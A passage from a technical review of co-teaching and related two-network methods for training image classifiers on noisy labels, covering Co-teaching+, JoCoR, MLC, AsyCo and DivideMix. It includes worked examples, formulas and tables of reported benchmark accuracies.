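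On the two CIFAR datasets, co-teaching's gain over self-selection was likewise large only with pair noise on CIFAR-10. The comparison with DisagreeNet is loose because DisagreeNet pools the networks' predictions and never swaps examples between them.

### Do two seeds give enough variety?

Tan, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Co-learning*, doubt that different starting points lead to different mistakes. They object that methods such as co-teaching rely on two networks to provide different views of the data, when the networks have the same architecture and differ mainly in their random initialisation. They expect the second network to add little information. Their own method uses a single network with two outputs. One learns from the noisy labels. The other learns without labels, by recognising altered versions of the same picture, so it can't copy labelling errors.

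Tan and colleagues don't measure how similar two co-teaching networks are. The figures from Bhojanapalli and colleagues support their objection for ordinary mistakes, which two networks mostly share. The consensus experiment is evidence against it for random wrong labels, which separate networks memorise almost independently. The objection is therefore strongest when the wrong labels follow patterns that a network could learn from the pictures.

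A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each network wrongly accepts 20% of the mislabelled examples. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If their errors are identical, both accept 20%. In between, with a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

In the test results above, the correlation between two networks' errors is about 0.57 on both CIFAR datasets and 0.76 on ImageNet. The table uses these values for comparison, although they are based on wrong predictions rather than wrongly accepted labels.

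| Correlation between errors | Wrong labels that both accept | Share of A's accepted wrong labels that B also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 20% |
| 0.57 (as on CIFAR) | 13% | 66% |
| 0.76 (as on ImageNet) | 16% | 81% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 100% |

In co-teaching, each network trains on everything its peer accepts, so 20% of the wrong labels still enter its training data. Suppose there are 1,000 mislabelled examples, and networks A and B each accept 200 of them. If their errors are independent, 40 of these examples are accepted by both. After the swap, A trains on the 200 that B accepted, including 160 that A had rejected. A therefore both accepts and trains on only 4% of the wrong labels, compared with 20% if it selected its own training data. The wrong labels that a network both accepts and trains on are the ones that contribute to confirmation bias.

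The same calculation applies to clean examples. If each network wrongly rejects 20% of them, only 4% reach neither network when the errors are independent, compared with 20% when the errors are identical.

### Wrong labels that both networks learn

Some wrong labels can be predicted from the picture, like the "cat" labels on low-contrast dogs in the experiments by Islam and colleagues. A network can learn such labels as a pattern instead of memorising them one by one. Two networks will then tend to learn them together, as they do with clean examples.

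*Late Stopping* (2023) identifies a related group, which it calls "hard mislabeled examples". These have a lower training loss with their wrong label than with the right one, because they resemble common members of the wrong class. A husky labelled "wolf" could be one. Both networks may accept it because it looks like a typical wolf. *Late Stopping* reports that such examples are a problem for all methods that select training data.

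DisagreeNet's results on real data suggest how often networks might learn the same errors. On Clothing1M, where an estimated 38% of labels are wrong, ten networks flagged only 17% of labels. The rest of the wrong labels may be errors that the networks learned together, although the 38% estimate could be inaccurate. Shwartz and colleagues also saw hardly any overfitting on this dataset. On ANIMAL-10N, DisagreeNet flagged 7.8% of labels, very close to the estimated 8%, though the matching total doesn't prove that it flagged the right ones.

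Pair noise near 50% can mislead both networks even if the label errors don't depend on the individual picture. Suppose a dataset contains 21 very similar white cats, and each has a 45% chance of being labelled "dog". There is a 32% chance that most of them will be labelled "dog". If that happens, both networks will tend to classify white cats as dogs, whatever their initialisations, because they learn from the same misleading labels. With 201 similar cats, the chance is still about 8%. With 50% symmetric noise and ten classes, each wrong class would get only about one of the 21 labels on average, so most of the cats would almost never be labelled "dog".

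### Clean examples that both networks reject

Two networks can also reject the same clean examples. In the experiment by Arpit and colleagues, networks got some pictures wrong with nearly every initialisation, and a second network would probably reject those pictures too.

Unusual members of a class are especially likely to be discarded by mistake. To reduce this risk, *Late Stopping* measures how long a network takes to learn each example, but it still removes some examples of rare subclasses along with the mislabelled ones. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* instead tracks how the network's confidence changes during training. Early on, confidence usually rises fastest for the true class, even when the given label is wrong. A clean but difficult picture may therefore have a high loss while the network's confidence in its label is rising. Tracking this trend can help a single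 network keep pictures that two networks would both reject if they compared only losses.

A rare class can disappear entirely in the same way. Suppose a class makes up 1% of the data and both networks drop 20% of each batch. They could drop every example of that class, and those examples would account for only a twentieth of what they discard.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues rank the "real" and "bogus" classes of their telescope images separately, partly to avoid discarding rare real objects. They compared this with ranking the whole batch together, using 4,820 detections they had checked by hand. The table shows how accuracy changed as they mislabelled more real objects as "bogus".

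| Added errors among "bogus" labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching, whole batch | Co-teaching, separate classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 15% | 86.6% | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| 25% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| 35% | 81.2% | 83.1% | 87.1% |

Separate ranking was clearly better only at the highest noise level. At 15% noise, ranking the whole batch together found 92.0% of the supernova-like objects, while separate ranking found 84.3%. At 35% noise, separate ranking classified about 190 more detections correctly, but most of these were bogus detections and only about six were supernova-like.

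Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues kept the two training classes almost equal in size, so their experiment provides little evidence about rarity. It mainly tests what happens when one class has much noisier labels than the other. The tests by Ma and colleagues, in which co-teaching lost two rare skin-lesion classes, are more direct evidence of the danger.

Two networks can filter out one class more than another even when neither is rare. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also tried Stochastic Co-teaching, a variant that sets its rejection threshold partly at random. In most of their training runs, it rejected mainly examples from one of the two equally large classes.

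## Should the two networks be kept apart or pushed to agree?

Different initialisations make two networks differ at the start of training, but co-teaching depends on them continuing to make different mistakes for hundreds of epochs. Yu and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on MNIST in ten trials and found that the total variation between their outputs shrank during training. Total variation is usually defined as half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one network gives "dog" 0.8 and "cat" 0.2, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4, the total variation is 0.2.

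Under co-teaching, the total variation between the two networks' predictions gradually fell. It often stayed high when the networks trained only on examples they disagreed about. Yu and colleagues conclude that co-teaching turns into self-selection, where each network in effect picks its own training examples, because swapping selections changes nothing once both networks select the same ones.

### Why the exchange pulls networks together

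Network B passes A the examples on which B has a low loss, so B already gives their labels a high probability. Training on them makes A give those labels a high probability too. A mistake can therefore return to the network that first made it, as with e in the batch of six. The training also makes the two networks select more similar examples.

Wang and Zhou prove a version of this for co-training, where each classifier labels new examples for the other. They show that retraining a classifier on these examples doesn't make it disagree more often with the peer that labelled them. The old classifier already fitted the old training set as well as possible, so the retrained one can't fit that set better. But the retrained classifier fits the old and new examples together at least as well as the old classifier does, so it must fit the new ones at least as well. The peer labelled those new examples,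 so fitting them means agreeing with the peer.

The theorem compares the retrained classifier with the peer's previous version. It doesn't guarantee that disagreement falls in every round, because the peer changes too. Co-teaching also trains on the given labels instead of the peer's predictions. In practice this makes little difference, since the given label of a low-loss example is usually the class the peer predicts.

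Liu and colleagues saw the same drift on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% pair noise, where their measure of divergence between the two networks fell during co-teaching while accuracy rose. *Imbalanced Medical Image Segmentation with Pixel-dependent Noisy Labels* (2025) reports the same drift in networks that label every pixel in an image. Its method adds a loss term that forces the two networks apart, because different initialisations guarantee a difference only at the start.

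Growing agreement isn't necessarily a fault, however. Two networks can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they must agree more as they improve. In a two-class problem with independent errors, two networks that are each wrong 30% of the time disagree on 42% of examples. If each is wrong only 5% of the time, they disagree on 9.5%, yet each is still right on 95% of the examples the other gets wrong. Total variation alone can't show whether two networks agree more because they have improved or because they have learned the same errors.

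The final scores also suggest that co-teaching does not completely decay into self-selection. With 45% pair noise on CIFAR-10, co-teaching finished about 15 points ahead of self-selection in two separate sets of experiments. Its two networks may still have been nearly identical by the end, since the lead could have come from avoiding early mistakes that a single network would have reinforced.

### Co-teaching+ trains on disputed examples

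Yu and colleagues' remedy, Co-teaching+, adds the disagreement rule from Decoupling to co-teaching. For each batch, the program does the following.

1. Both networks predict a class for every example.
2. The program keeps only the examples for which the two predictions differ.
3. Each network selects the fraction of these on which its own loss is lowest, using co-teaching's keep rate.
4. Each network trains on its peer's selection.

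If too few low-loss examples remain, the networks train on the disputed examples without this second filter.

Suppose the batch of six comes from a two-class problem. A network then predicts an example's given label whenever its loss on that example is below 0.69. The networks agree on a and d, so the program drops both, although both are clean. That leaves b, c, e and f, two of which are mislabelled. With a keep rate of two thirds, rounded up to three examples, A selects b, c and e, and B selects b, c and f. After the swap, each network trains on two clean examples and one mislabelled one, so label precision is 67%, down from 75% under co-teaching.

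The keep rate makes this worse, because it depends on the noise rate of the whole dataset, and disputed examples can be noisier than average. When Sun, Xing and colleagues ran Decoupling on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, only 40.5% of the disputed examples had correct labels. If Co-teaching+ kept half of such a set, at least 19% of the examples it kept would be mislabelled, even with a perfect ranking.

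For real-world noise, Yu and colleagues use a second schedule that continues to lower the keep rate after the first ten epochs. With an estimated noise rate of 30%, the keep rate falls to 70% by epoch 10 and would reach 40% by epoch 200. They say this protects against a poor estimate of the noise rate, but it could also compensate for the extra noise among examples on which the networks disagree.

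The method was tested on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes. The table gives average accuracy over the last ten epochs.

| Noise | Ordinary training | Self-selection | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 35.56% | 45.49% | 45.60% | 47.73% |
| Symmetric 50% | 19.58% | 35.47% | 37.09% | 41.19% |
| Pair 45% | 26.14% | 26.22% | 27.41% | 26.54% |

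Under 50% symmetric noise, Co-teaching+ scored four points higher than co-teaching, but under pair noise it scored almost one point lower. The pair result is weak evidence about the value of disagreement, because none of these methods beat ordinary training by more than 1.3 points under pair noise.

The networks also ran plain co-teaching for the first 100 of the 200 epochs on this dataset. This warm-up lasted 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100. The results therefore support switching to disputed examples partway through training rather than using them from the start.

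In another test, Yu and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with pictures from other datasets and left the labels unchanged. In all three versions of this test, co-teaching+ and co-teaching finished within half a point of each other, and self-selection was at most 0.9 points behind the better of the two.

### JoCoR rewards agreement

Wei and colleagues instead pushed the two networks to agree, in a method called JoCoR (joint training with co-regularisation). They object that the examples the networks disagree on are few and often mislabelled, and that selecting only those with small loss leaves even fewer. If two networks disagree on 13 examples in a batch of 128 and the keep rate is 20%, each trains on about three.

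Wei and colleagues also doubt that Co-teaching+ keeps the networks apart. When both networks train on an example they disagree about, both move towards its given label, so they tend to end up agreeing. Wei and colleagues therefore see the disagreement rule as another way of bringing the networks together, but one that wastes most of the data. Yu and colleagues' measurements show that this convergence can at least be slow. The two positions are compatible if training makes the networks agree on individual examples while they still differ on others.

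JoCoR gives each example one joint loss:

ℓ = (1 − λ)[−log p₁(y) − log p₂(y)] + λ[KL(p₁‖p₂) + KL(p₂‖p₁)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities and y is the given label. The first bracket is the sum of the networks' ordinary losses. The second measures how much their predictions differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, and is zero when the predictions are identical. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to agreement. The program selects the examples with the lowest joint loss, and both networks train on these examples to reduce that loss.

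For the two-class batch of six, the two brackets come to:

| Example | Label | Sum of ordinary losses | Difference between predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | right | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| b | right | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| c | right | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| d | right | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| e | wrong | 2.15 | 1.89 |
| f | wrong | 2.28 | 1.85 |

In both columns, the four clean examples rank ahead of the two mislabelled ones, so JoCoR selects the right four whatever the value of λ. Wei and colleagues expect this pattern, arguing that different networks will agree on the labels of most examples but are unlikely to agree on an incorrect label.

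A high λ can make JoCoR select a mislabelled example ahead of a clean one because the networks agree on it. Suppose both networks give a wrong label a probability of 0.05 and their predictions match. Their ordinary losses add up to 6.0, but with λ = 0.95 the joint loss is 0.30. Clean example b, on which the networks disagree, has a joint loss of 0.65, so JoCoR would select the mislabelled example first.

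That doesn't seem to do much harm in practice. Wei and colleagues tried λ values of 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95 on MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, and both accuracy and label precision improved with each increase. Perhaps the agreement term soon makes the predictions so similar that the second bracket is small for nearly every example, so the ranking depends on the ordinary losses.

The table gives their results at the end of training. "One-sided 40%" means that 40% of the labels are wrong in half of the classes and none are wrong in the rest, so 20% are wrong overall.

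| Dataset and noise | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | JoCoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 78.23% | 78.71% | 85.73% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 71.30% | 57.05% | 79.41% |
| CIFAR-10, one-sided 40% | 73.78% | 68.84% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 43.73% | 49.27% | 53.01% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 34.96% | 40.04% | 43.49% |
| CIFAR-100, one-sided 40% | 28.35% | 33.62% | 32.70% |
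| Clothing1M | 68.51% | 58.79% | 69.79% |

JoCoR came first in six of the seven settings. Most of its gain over co-teaching seems to come from the agreement term. Without that term (λ = 0), JoCoR reduces to joint selection, which only matched co-teaching on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, adding the term almost eliminated the late decline in accuracy.

JoCoR had an advantage in this comparison because Wei and colleagues chose its λ from 19 values using correctly labelled validation pictures, while co-teaching has no such setting to tune. They also didn't test 45% pair noise.

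### Is there a best distance?

Liu and colleagues argue that the two networks should differ moderately. They plotted co-teaching's accuracy against the divergence between its networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with several kinds of noise, and found that accuracy first rose with divergence and then fell. They state two "lemmas", that mutual learning tends to make predictions consistent and that it requires some disagreement. These are not proved, and Liu and colleagues describe them as observations from experiments.

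The curve doesn't show that moderate divergence causes high accuracy, because both change during training. Untrained networks differ a lot and are inaccurate, while late in training they are similar and may have memorised wrong labels. If the points come from different stages of training, accuracy would peak at moderate divergence even if divergence had no effect. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they varied divergence. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, directly changed the pressure to agree in their test of λ, and more pressure was better up to the highest value they tried.

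MLC, the method Liu and colleagues propose, stands for mutual label correction. It keeps co-teaching's exchange between networks and adds a penalty for having similar weights:

penalty = 1/‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

The penalty's denominator is the straight-line distance between the two networks' weights, so the penalty grows as the networks approach each other. The penalty is 1 at a distance of 1 and only 0.02 at a distance of 50, so it has little influence on networks that are already far apart unless its coefficient in the total loss is very large.

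Distant weights don't guarantee different predictions either, as with the two cat networks whose hidden units were in opposite orders. Two networks could therefore, in principle, satisfy MLC's penalty while making exactly the same mistakes.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods in their own runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These are the accuracies at the end of training.

| Dataset and noise | Ordinary | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | JoCoR | MLC |
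|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair 45% | 55.72% | 88.40% | 81.61% | 90.18% | 90.28% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 45.09% | 69.37% | 51.07% | 76.94% | 80.45% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 15.36% | 16.92% | 13.65% | 22.19% | 41.48% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 20% | 70.68% | 73.61% | 67.61% | 80.68% | 84.56% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 44.09% | 52.78% | 41.32% | 45.08% | 64.16% |

MLC beat the other four methods in every row, but it also corrects the labels during training. Liu and colleagues don't report a run without the distance penalty, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the penalty. MLC pushes the networks apart and JoCoR pushes them together, but the two methods did about equally well on Clothing1M. MLC reached 69.8%, 0.01 points more than the JoCoR result that Liu and colleagues took from Wei and colleagues.

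The last row is the most informative. On CIFAR-10, JoCoR beat co-teaching by seven points with 20% pair noise but lost to it by almost eight with 45%. Even at its best epoch with 45% noise, JoCoR reached only 48.6% accuracy, below ordinary training's best of 50.8%.

### Training the two networks differently

Two networks can also stay different because they learn in different ways. *Asymmetric Co-teaching with Multi-view Consensus for Noisy Label Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, AsyCo. Its classification net learns with ordinary cross-entropy on class probabilities that sum to 1, so a higher probability for one class leaves less for the others. Its reference net makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, so it can rate several classes as likely for the same picture.

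After a warm-up on all the labels, the program compares each picture's given label, the classification net's first choice and the reference net's top few choices, rather than ranking examples by loss. It treats the label as clean if it is among the reference net's choices, even if the classification net predicts something else. It discards the picture if none of the three match, and treats the remaining pictures as mislabelled.

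When both networks agree on a class that differs from the given label, the program changes the label used to train the reference net. It adds the agreed class if the reference net also supports the given label, and otherwise replaces the given label with the agreed class.

Liu, Chen and colleagues then trained both networks with ordinary cross-entropy and left the rest of the method unchanged. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under label noise that depends on the individual picture.

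| Noise rate | Different losses | Same loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.00% | 95.22% | 0.8 points |
| 30% | 95.82% | 94.83% | 1.0 |
| 40% | 95.01% | 83.48% | 11.5 |
| 50% | 94.13% | 64.96% | 29.2 |

This is strong evidence that two random starts can fail to be enough when wrong labels are common and depend on the image. On CIFAR-100, using the same loss reduced performance by a smaller amount, between 2.7 and 5.5 points.

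Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the networks disagreeing less and overfitting to the same wrong labels. But their other tests suggest that the reference net may also be useful because it is more resistant to noise. A network trained on yes-or-no questions learns more slowly than one trained with cross-entropy, and it also memorises wrong labels more slowly. Training both networks on yes-or-no questions would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report this test.

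Experiments on image segmentation offer a cleaner comparison, though they don't use noisy human labels. In *Diverse Cotraining Makes Strong Semi-Supervised Segmentor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks on a few correctly labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones, which each network labelled for its peer. They scored the networks by mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

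With 331 labelled pictures, two networks given ordinary colour pictures scored 65.7. Two given the pictures as frequency patterns, a form similar to the one JPEG files use, scored 65.3. When each network was given a different form, they scored 69.5 and 69.0. Neither form was better alone, so the gain of almost four points probably comes from the difference between the two forms. The gain shrank to about 1.5 points when Li, Wang and colleagues also distorted the pictures heavily during training, which raised all the scores.

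They also paired a convolutional network with a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of a picture more directly. The convolutional network's score rose from 65.7 to 71.6. However, two transformers scored 71.0, so most of the gain could come from learning from a stronger network.

### A bound that improves with difference

Li, Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on each network's error. Suppose there are l labelled and u unlabelled examples, and the two networks start with error rates of at most b₁ and b₂. If d is the share of examples on which the first network, after retraining, disagrees with its peer's previous version, the first network's error is at most

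(l·b₁ + u·b₂ − u·d) / l,

or zero if this is negative. With 100 examples of each kind and initial error rates of 20%, the limit is 20% when d is 0.2 and 10% when d is 0.3. The retrained network is therefore sure to improve only if it disagrees with its peer more often than the peer could be wrong.

More difference can't always be better, although the formula seems to imply that it is. At d = 0.4, the limit is zero. Yet if the peer is wrong on at most 20% of examples, a network that disagrees with it on 40% must be wrong on at least 20%. In this example, the limit can be reached only if d is at most 0.3, and any disagreement beyond that has to come from additional mistakes.

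The theorem assumes that the initial labels are correct, that the program relabels all the unlabelled data before each round of training and uses all of it, and that each network then finds the best possible fit. It also assumes that the labelled set is large enough to guarantee the initial error rates.

A further condition almost rules out deep networks by limiting l·b₁. For large u, l·b₁ can be no more than about half the logarithm of 2πu·b₂. But guaranteeing the initial error rate requires l·b₁ to be at least log(H/δ), where H is the number of different models that training could produce and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If u·b₂ is a million and δ is 5%, H can be no more than about 125, which is fewer than the 128 possible settings of a model with seven on-off weights.

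The theorem therefore gives little support for pushing deep networks apart, and it assumes that all the human labels are correct. Li, Wang and colleagues themselves warn against judging a method by the rate of agreement alone.

### When agreement is evidence

The results conflict less once we consider why two networks agree. If wrong labels are random, separately trained networks memorise them largely independently, so a label that both networks predict is probably right, and one they disagree on is more likely to be wrong. JoCoR uses this agreement to help select training examples. Its agreement term also makes it harder for one network to memorise a wrong label that the other does not predict.

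Co-teaching+ instead trains on the examples the two networks disagree about. In Liu, Jiang and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, its accuracy peaked at 72.0%, about the same as co-teaching's 72.1%. It then fell to 51.1%, while co-teaching's fell only to 69.4%. We would expect this drop if a growing share of the disputed examples had wrong labels that only one network had memorised.

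But the networks also disagree about some correctly labelled pictures that are difficult to classify, and these are worth training on. Such disagreements should be more common when there are many classes. Bhojanapalli and colleagues' networks, for example, disagreed far more often on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. This could explain why Co-teaching+ beat co-teaching under moderate symmetric noise on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet but did much worse on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise. Results on MNIST conflict. With 20% symmetric noise, Co-teaching+ beat co-teaching by 2.7 points in Wei and colleagues' runs but lost by 0.8 in those of Liu, Jiang and colleagues.

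Agreement is much weaker evidence when the wrong labels form a pattern, because both networks can learn the same pattern. Pushing them to agree then removes differences that might have exposed the error. This fits JoCoR's poor result on CIFAR-10 with 45% pair noise. JoCoR did well on MNIST at the same noise rate, perhaps because digits are easy enough for both networks to learn the correct pattern first.

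When label errors follow a pattern, the two networks need to differ in a way that lasts even when they train on the same wrong labels. AsyCo trains them with different losses, and the segmentation pairs give them different forms of input. Neither method trains only on examples the networks disagree on, so networks can be kept different without the rule that makes Co-teaching+ fragile.

A weakness of this explanation is that the crucial JoCoR result comes from a single group, which doesn't say what value of λ it used. A value that suits random errors may be far too high for pair noise. Wei and colleagues published the effect of λ only for symmetric noise on MNIST. Repeating that test on CIFAR-10 with 45% pair noise would show whether the harm comes from agreement itself or from setting λ too high.

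## Can the rejected examples still be used?

When co-teaching drops an example, it loses the picture along with the suspect label, even though a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" is still usable. With 50% noise on CIFAR-10, each network skips about 25,000 of the 50,000 training pictures in every epoch after the tenth.

Semi-supervised learning can use the rejected examples. It trains a network on labelled and unlabelled examples together, often by having the network guess the missing labels. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) combines this method with two networks that filter examples for each other.

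### How DivideMix works

1. Both networks first train on all the labels in the ordinary way, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 30 on CIFAR-100.
2. At the start of each later epoch, the program computes each network's loss on every training example. It then fits a mixture of two bell curves to each network's losses. The curve with the lower mean stands for clean examples, and each example gets a probability w of belonging to it.
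3. The networks swap these probabilities. Network A keeps the labels of examples to which B's mixture gives a w of at least 0.5, and treats the rest as unlabelled. Network B does the same with A's mixture.
4. For each labelled example, the program refines the label by averaging it with the prediction of the network in training.
5. For each unlabelled example, it guesses a label by averaging both networks' predictions.
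6. It blends random pairs of pictures, along with their labels, and trains on the blends. A blend of 70% cat and 30% ship has the label "70% cat, 30% ship".

The last step comes from MixMatch, an earlier semi-supervised method. The networks take turns to train, and after training the program averages their predictions.

As *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) points out, DivideMix splits the whole dataset once per epoch instead of batch by batch, and the mixture determines how many examples pass. In principle, the user therefore doesn't need to know the noise rate. But Li, Socher and Hoi used a small validation set to choose how much weight to give the guessed labels at each noise level, and the best weight ranged from 0 to 150.

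The split works only if the losses form two separate groups. Islam and colleagues note that co-teaching and DivideMix both depend on wrong labels being harder to fit than correct ones. When examples are mislabelled only as similar classes, a network can fit the wrong labels during the warm-up, so nearly all the losses end up close to zero. For this kind of noise, Li, Socher and Hoi therefore penalise confident predictions during the warm-up, which spreads the losses out.

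### One picture through the formulas

Suppose a cat is labelled "dog" and network A is training, so B's losses decide what happens to the picture. With losses rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability that a label with loss ℓ is clean is

w = π₁N(ℓ; μ₁, σ₁) / [π₁N(ℓ; μ₁, σ₁) + π₂N(ℓ; μ₂, σ₂)].

N is the height of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and π is the share of examples that belong to that curve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the clean curve has a mean of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.1 and 60% of the examples, while the other curve has a mean of 0.6, a standard deviation of 0.2 and 40% of the examples. Then w is 0.93 for a loss of 0.2, 0.56 for a loss of 0.3 and 0.05 for a loss of 0.4.

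If B's loss on the cat is 0.3, the picture just passes and keeps its label. The refinement formula is

refined label = w × given label + (1 − w) × A's prediction.

If A gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, the refined label is 0.65 "dog" and 0.35 "cat". The program then squares both numbers and rescales them to add up to 1, which sharpens the label to 0.77 "dog" and 0.23 "cat".

The label is still mostly wrong, although A had recognised the cat. The same is true of any wrong label that passes, because w is at least 0.5 and the given label therefore keeps at least half the weight. Refinement can weaken that label but can't make another class more likely than the given one.

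If B's loss had been 0.4, the split would have rejected the picture's label. Suppose B gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. The two predictions for "cat" then average 0.7, which sharpening raises to 0.84. In this example, A learns more from the picture when the split rejects its label.

### How guessed labels can entrench mistakes

Guessing labels creates a second kind of confirmation bias. A network can now guess a wrong label and train on it, as well as entrench wrong labels that came with the data. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) says that incorrect guesses reinforce the errors that caused them, and *DualFete* (2025) adds that the model becomes more confident in its mistakes and harder to correct.

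Sharpening speeds this up. Suppose a single network gives an unlabelled image of a cat a 0.6 probability of being a dog. Sharpening turns this into a target of 0.69. If the network fits each target exactly, the next two targets are 0.84 and 0.96, with no human label involved.

DivideMix's two networks exchange information at three points. They swap splits, which serves the same purpose as co-teaching's swap of selections. In refinement, the peer's w also determines how far a network may replace a given label with its own prediction. In guessing, the peer supplies half the prediction. If B gives the cat a 0.2 probability of being a dog, averaging that with A's 0.6 gives 0.4, which sharpens to a target of 0.31 "dog", so A's mistake now shrinks.

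The third exchange offers less protection than the first two, because each network still supplies half of the guess it trains on. If A is 90% sure that a picture of a cat shows a dog, and B is 70% sure it shows a cat, the average favours "dog", so B trains on A's error. Averaging also doesn't help when both networks make the same mistake.

Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, measured how much a model's predictions help on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 labelled by paid workers, in which about 40% of the labels are wrong. Among examples with losses low enough to look clean, the model's prediction matched the given label 99.7% of the time but was right only 74.7% of the time. About a quarter of these labels were therefore wrong, and refining them with the model's predictions would have changed almost nothing.

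### How much comes from the second network?

Li, Socher and Hoi repeated their experiments with one network that splits the data, refines labels and guesses labels for itself. They also trained the usual pair but tested only one of its networks. The table gives accuracy at the best epoch. Symmetric noise of 90% means that 90% of the labels are redrawn at random from all the classes, which leaves 19% of CIFAR-10 labels correct. Asymmetric noise changes labels only to similar classes, such as deer to horse. The last column gives the difference between the pair and the single network as a share of the total gain over ordinary training.

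| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | One network throughout | Pair, one tested | Pair, averaged | Share of gain from the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 86.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 96.1% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 79.4% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 94.6% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 62.9% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 93.2% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 90% | 42.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 76.0% | 5% |
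| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 85.0% | 91.9% | 92.7% | 93.4% | 18% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 62.0% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 77.3% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 46.7% | 72.3% | 72.8% | 74.6% | 8% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 19.9% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 60.2% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 90% | 10.1% | 27.7% | 29.9% | 31.5% | 18% |

A single network achieves at least 82% of the gain in every setting. The second network adds between 0.6 and 3.8 points, and much of that comes from averaging predictions at the end. With 20% noise on CIFAR-100, for example, averaging adds 2.1 points, while the exchange during training adds only 0.4.

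The exchange helps more as symmetric noise increases. On CIFAR-100, its contribution rises from 0.4 points at 20% noise to 2.2 at 90%, as expected if the networks are filtering out each other's mistakes. The smallest differences could be due to chance, because the results don't include a measure of how much they vary between runs.

Semi-supervised training explains only part of the remaining gain, because blending pictures helps even without splitting the data or guessing labels. With 80% noise on CIFAR-10, blending alone raised the best accuracy from 62.9% to 71.6%. Adding splitting and relabelling raised it to 92.6% with one network and 93.2% with two. With 20% noise, blending alone reached 95.6%, more than the single-network version of DivideMix, but fell to 92.3% by the end of training.

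The guessed labels didn't always have a direct role either. For 20% symmetric and 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, and for both datasets of web pictures, Li, Socher and Hoi set the weight of the loss on unlabelled examples to zero. Rejected pictures then affected training mainly as the smaller part of a blend with a labelled picture. DivideMix still reached 77.3% accuracy on mini-WebVision, a set of about 60,000 web pictures in 50 classes, compared with 63.6% for co-teaching.

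Under asymmetric noise, label refinement affected accuracy more than the second network did. Without refinement, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.7%. Weakening wrong labels evidently helps even if refinement never replaces them.

Li, Socher and Hoi didn't train the two networks without the rejected pictures, which would have shown directly how much those pictures contribute. They also didn't test 45% pair noise, where co-teaching's second network had its largest effect.

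### Later methods with two networks

In MLC, a 2022 method by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, both networks correct one shared set of labels. Each example has an adjustable score for every class, and the scores initially favour the given label. Training updates the scores using the sum of the two networks' gradients, so a label changes quickly when the gradients point the same way and hardly at all when they point in opposite directions.

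Fan and Li object to a different feature of DivideMix and similar methods, the use of one number to set the trust in both the given label and the model's prediction. If the given label's weight w is 0.2, the prediction automatically gets a weight of 0.8, however unreliable it is. Their add-on, TRACE, scores the two separately. The given label's weight is its score s, and the prediction's weight is (1 − s) times a score based on the model's confidence. If the scores are 0.2 and 0.3, the weights are 0.2 and 0.24, and the example counts for less in training because neither source is reliable.

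TRACE raised DivideMix's accuracy by an average of 0.8 points over ten CIFAR settings, and from 74.8% to 77.6% on Clothing1M. It also relies less on an example's given label when the two networks predict different classes. Removing that rule lowered accuracy by about half a point on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise. However, a network's confident predictions can be wrong. TRACE raised the accuracy of the guesses on rejected and uncertain examples by only 0.7 points in CIFAR-100N, compared with 11.8 points in CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise.

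*XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for more clean examples among each picture's neighbours, which are the ten pictures most similar to it. A separate network, trained without labels on other pictures, finds these neighbours. If a selected picture has a neighbour with the same label, the program selects the neighbour too. It also estimates the labels of rejected pictures from the predictions for their neighbours. The two main networks still select examples for each other.

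With 90% noise on CIFAR-10, these changes raised DivideMix's accuracy from 76.0% to 91.2%, even though the selected labels became less accurate.

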